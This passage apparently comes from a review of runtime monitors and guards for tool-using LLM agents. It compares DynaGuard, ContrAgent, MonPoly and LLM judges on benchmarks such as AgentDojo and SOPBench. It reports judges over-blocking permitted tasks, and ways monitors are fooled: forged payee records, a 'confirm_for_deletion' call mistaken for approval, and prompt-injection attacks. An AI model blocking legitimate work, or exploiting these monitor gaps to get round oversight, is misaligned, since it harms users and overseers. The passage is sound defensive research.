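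DynaGuard doubled the share of compliant retail runs, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. DynaGuard also offered no visible protection against customers with forbidden goals. The agent carried out the harmful retail task in 10 of 51 runs with DynaGuard and in 7 of 51 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

The comparison is not entirely fair to DynaGuard, because Agent-C could check in the database who owned an order, and Kamath and colleagues describe no such access for DynaGuard. But the transcript alone was enough to avoid some of DynaGuard's errors. In one run, a customer wanted to return a camera, and the agent looked up the order without identifying the customer first. The policy prohibited this, and DynaGuard missed the violation even though the transcript showed no identification.

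AgentSpec's errors probably have a different cause. It failed to enforce some restrictions on flight cancellations, and Kamath and colleagues note that frameworks of this kind cannot refer to the state of the tools. Its rules may therefore omit conditions that depend on that state, and AgentSpec would then miss violations even when it runs the rules correctly.

More capable models broke the policy less often. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 93% of ordinary retail runs and 70% of airline runs, and GPT-5 did about as well. Agent-C raised both models' compliance to 100% and their task success by 1.5 to 5 percentage points. Kamath and colleagues did not test DynaGuard or AgentSpec with either model, and both models are now about a year old.

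### Violations made of legitimate calls

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, which enforces *contracts* that pair an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. For instance, if the policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit. Because the two are separate, an operator can tell whether the agent or its surroundings failed. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software ContrAgent builds on.

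A language model drafts the contracts from policy documents, and people review them. During a run, ContrAgent enforces the contracts without a model. It uses fixed tests on tool names, arguments, text patterns and counters to produce events, then checks their order with LTL progression. When it refuses a call, its message to the agent can include what to do first, such as checking the refund policy.

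Xiao and colleagues give four rules that an agent can break with calls that are all legitimate individually:

| Rule | Example of a violation | What the monitor has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only after a policy check | refund without a check | whether a check has occurred |
| No changes to a file after a money-laundering check | check, change | whether the check has occurred |
| At most two transfers | three transfers | the number of transfers so far |
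| After reading untrusted content, a send needs a new confirmation | read, send | whether such a read has occurred since the last confirmation |

The second rule has the same structure as the read-send rule. ContrAgent caught one violating trace for each rule and passed the compliant ones. A filter that judges each call separately misses all four violating traces by construction, so this is more a demonstration than a test.

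The fourth rule also shows how a formula can differ from the sentence it is meant to express. Xiao and colleagues' formula forbids sending before a confirmation but leaves out reading. It therefore accepts "confirm, read, send", which breaks the rule, and rejects an unconfirmed send by an agent that has read nothing untrusted, which the rule allows. A correct formula would resemble the approval rule, with the run starting in the approved state and each untrusted read revoking approval.

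### A compiled monitor and a judge on the same tasks

Xiao and colleagues also compared ContrAgent with a learned monitor on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer service tasks in seven domains such as banking and healthcare. Each domain has a written operating procedure that permits some tasks and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was tested on 40 tasks per domain. In one version, a second language model judged every call against the procedure.

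| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it let the agent complete only a quarter of the permitted ones. This share fell as procedures grew longer, from 68% with one or two constraints to 6% with ten or more. Under ContrAgent, the agent completed at least 77% of permitted tasks at every length. Alamdari and colleagues similarly found that when language models checked between 1 and 20 temporal rules at once on artificial traces, their accuracy fell as the number of rules grew.

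SOPBench gives ContrAgent one advantage by supplying each procedure as a tree of constraints. Xiao and colleagues compiled these trees directly, so ContrAgent didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of ambiguous prose. The comparison also covers only one judge.

Other judges block much less. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares a language-model judge with a new guard that checks actions against an editable tree of policies. It reports that the agent completed 57 of 64 ordinary tasks with the judge and 51 with the new guard. Review took 4.8 seconds per task with the judge and 1.3 seconds with the new guard. Neither let an attacker fully achieve a goal. Explicit rules about the permitted scope supported both guards, so the judge's results are not due to the judge alone.

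Agents may fail to complete tasks safely even when an enforcer blocks unsafe actions accurately. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe a test on τ-bench in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C and ContrAgent did far better, perhaps because they check the whole history and help the agent find a permitted alternative. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very low-certainty for seven of their nine main claims, including this one, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

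### Few direct comparisons

Few studies test a language-model judge and a compiled monitor on the same rule and the same traces. In live tests, each guard changes what the agent does next, so the traces differ after the first refusal. Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on identical recorded logs, but they used TRAC's own verdicts as the reference.

*AgentLTL* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison. It reports how often a compiled check and a language model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted an agent's answer as supported by its tool results. On 1,917 traces, the compiled check accepted 20.9% of the answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 6.4%.

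The judge and the compiled check agreed on 77.6% of the traces. Because both rejected most answers, independent verdicts with the same acceptance rates would agree on about 75%. The figures imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both, so most of the answers that the judge accepted failed the compiled check. The agreement rate alone does not show which of the two was right.

*PROBE* (2026) compares a language-model judge with two of the paper's authors, who labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed with each other on only one. The judge reported violations in 159 of the other 207. For one policy that the paper classes as critical, the human labellers confirmed none of the violations the judge reported, and for another they confirmed 18%. The four policies tested were the ones the paper left to a judge instead of a fixed check, so they may be unusually hard to decide.

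### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Recorded runs let researchers test different monitors on identical traces. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays three public collections through MonPoly, a compiled monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to individual payees or files and to elapsed time. AgentDojo contains runs of office, banking and travel agents, and in some runs the data the agents read contained malicious instructions. STAC contains 483 attacks in which harmless-looking tool calls lead to a harmful one. R-Judge contains 571 agent records labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

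The study uses five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- disabling a protection
- moving money
- sending data outside
- changing a device or its settings

A list of keywords assigns each tool to one of these kinds. The results for AgentDojo come from runs with GPT-4o.

| Records | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
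| successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| ordinary AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

An enforcer that interfered with 29.3% of ordinary runs would be hard to use, though those runs would not necessarily fail, because a live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for approval. The detection rate overstates how many attacks an enforcer could prevent if it acted only on the final harmful call. In AgentDojo, a rule fired before that call in 52.4% of successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%. An enforcer that checks calls before they run could stop both groups.

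These rates are weak evidence about temporal monitoring because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals. The user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rule "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore flags every payment, and a filter that looked only for payment tools would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where ordinary users also make payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

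STAC's users have more turns, but only 3 of the 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. Approvals are rare because of how these benchmarks work, since they are common elsewhere. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so it cannot be used to measure how well approval rules detect attacks.

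### A history that the monitor can trust

Temporal rules work better when the trace contains the facts they check. The study compares two banking runs in which the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the payee appears among the past transactions, while in the other, the payee's account number appears only in an email. Both runs use the same three tools, but a rule that allows payments only to known payees can distinguish them.

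On GPT-4o's banking runs, this rule flagged 6 of 25 ordinary runs, while the general payment rule flagged 11. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients reduced the number of flagged ordinary runs from 7 to 5 out of 46, and detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%. In larger samples from all the models in AgentDojo, the two narrower rules removed 112 false alarms. They could not add any, because each fires only where the corresponding general rule does.

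The record of known payees has to be trustworthy too. A simple version of the rule accepted any payee that appeared in a field resembling an account record, even if the text came from an untrusted source. Forged records made it accept 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged, and 99% for email recipients.

A stricter version counts a payee as known only if a lookup made by the agent returned the name. The same forgeries no longer worked, and results were unchanged on the original runs, in which nobody tried to mislead the monitor. The stricter version still depends on the lookup tool, which an attacker might compromise.

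The study concludes that temporal monitoring is useful when the trace contains a trustworthy history. None of the three collections records real times or the state of the tools before and after a call. The study proposes recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data and an approval number that links a permission to a specific action. The program that executes the calls could record most of these with little overhead, but an approval number is useful only if the user gets a chance to approve the action.

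### Errors of the rule, the labeller and the monitor

A compiled enforcer can give a wrong verdict because of an error in the rule, the labels or the program that checks the labels against the rule. A language-model judge interprets the rule, recognises the events and tracks their order in one step, so its verdict alone doesn't show which of these went wrong.

The checking program seems to cause few errors, because three monitors flagged the same 347 STAC attacks: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof, and the separately developed DejaVu.

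Labelling causes more errors. The study's keyword list matched the hand labels exactly for 47 of 54 tool names. An early version treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it mislabelled tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a second error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. In one STAC attack, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The labeller counts the first call as an approval, even though it does not show that any person agreed, so MonPoly raises no alarm.

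The choice of rules can matter even more. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe R-Judge records. On the same records, ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Both monitors are compiled, but Xiao and colleagues based ContrAgent's contracts on R-Judge's own list of risks and could use text patterns as events. The same contracts might do worse on records with other risks.

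On SOPBench, Xiao and colleagues could separate the effect of labelling errors from that of missing contracts. Their contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded violations. Correcting the most influential label raised this only to 75.4%, and they attribute the remaining quarter to missing contracts. SOPBench's events are mostly tool calls and their results, which are easy to label, so labelling errors would probably matter more in tasks that depend on free text.

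Language models can help write rules, but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language and got the same scores with Qwen3-8B as with their own rules, though identical scores on 115 tasks don't prove the rules are equivalent. According to *NOMOS* (2026), the rules that a language model generated in AgentSpec's tests on robots and similar agents had a precision of 95.56% but a recall of only 70.96%. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

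A trivial rule can distort results even when it is translated correctly. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 completed no task four times in a row without a violation, but almost all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was excluded, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks four times in a row without a violation, depending on the domain.

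### Combining different kinds of monitor

No single formalism suits every rule for agents. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) proves that no fixed formula in MonPoly's logic can express a certain spatial rule for maps of every size, because checking the rule requires following connections of any length. Monitors like DejaVu can test whether two values are equal but not which is larger, so they cannot check a minimum distance.

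Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, connects different monitors to the same agent and gives each one its own view of the events. The experiment uses two monitors on an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident and then sends a report. The temporal monitor runs a fixed formula in an existing tool, Reelay. Before any repair, it requires an approval within the last six steps and a backup point within the last three. The report monitor is a hand-written program that checks the report's destination and text. The experiment does not rank a range of formalisms, and it includes no learned guard.

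In seven scripted runs, the agent made 6 unsafe requests and 28 safe ones:

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor received only a yes-or-no label for whether a report contained a secret, and in one run that label was wrong. The report monitor caught the error because it read the report's text. The temporal monitor caught missing or outdated approvals, which the report monitor could not detect. The secret in this test was a fixed string, so the result doesn't show how well a program would recognise secrets in ordinary prose.

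In a second experiment, each report needed an approval for the same incident. With complete information, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the temporal monitor's input, it allowed a report about one incident based on an approval for another. When the temporal monitor received the reporting calls but not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports.
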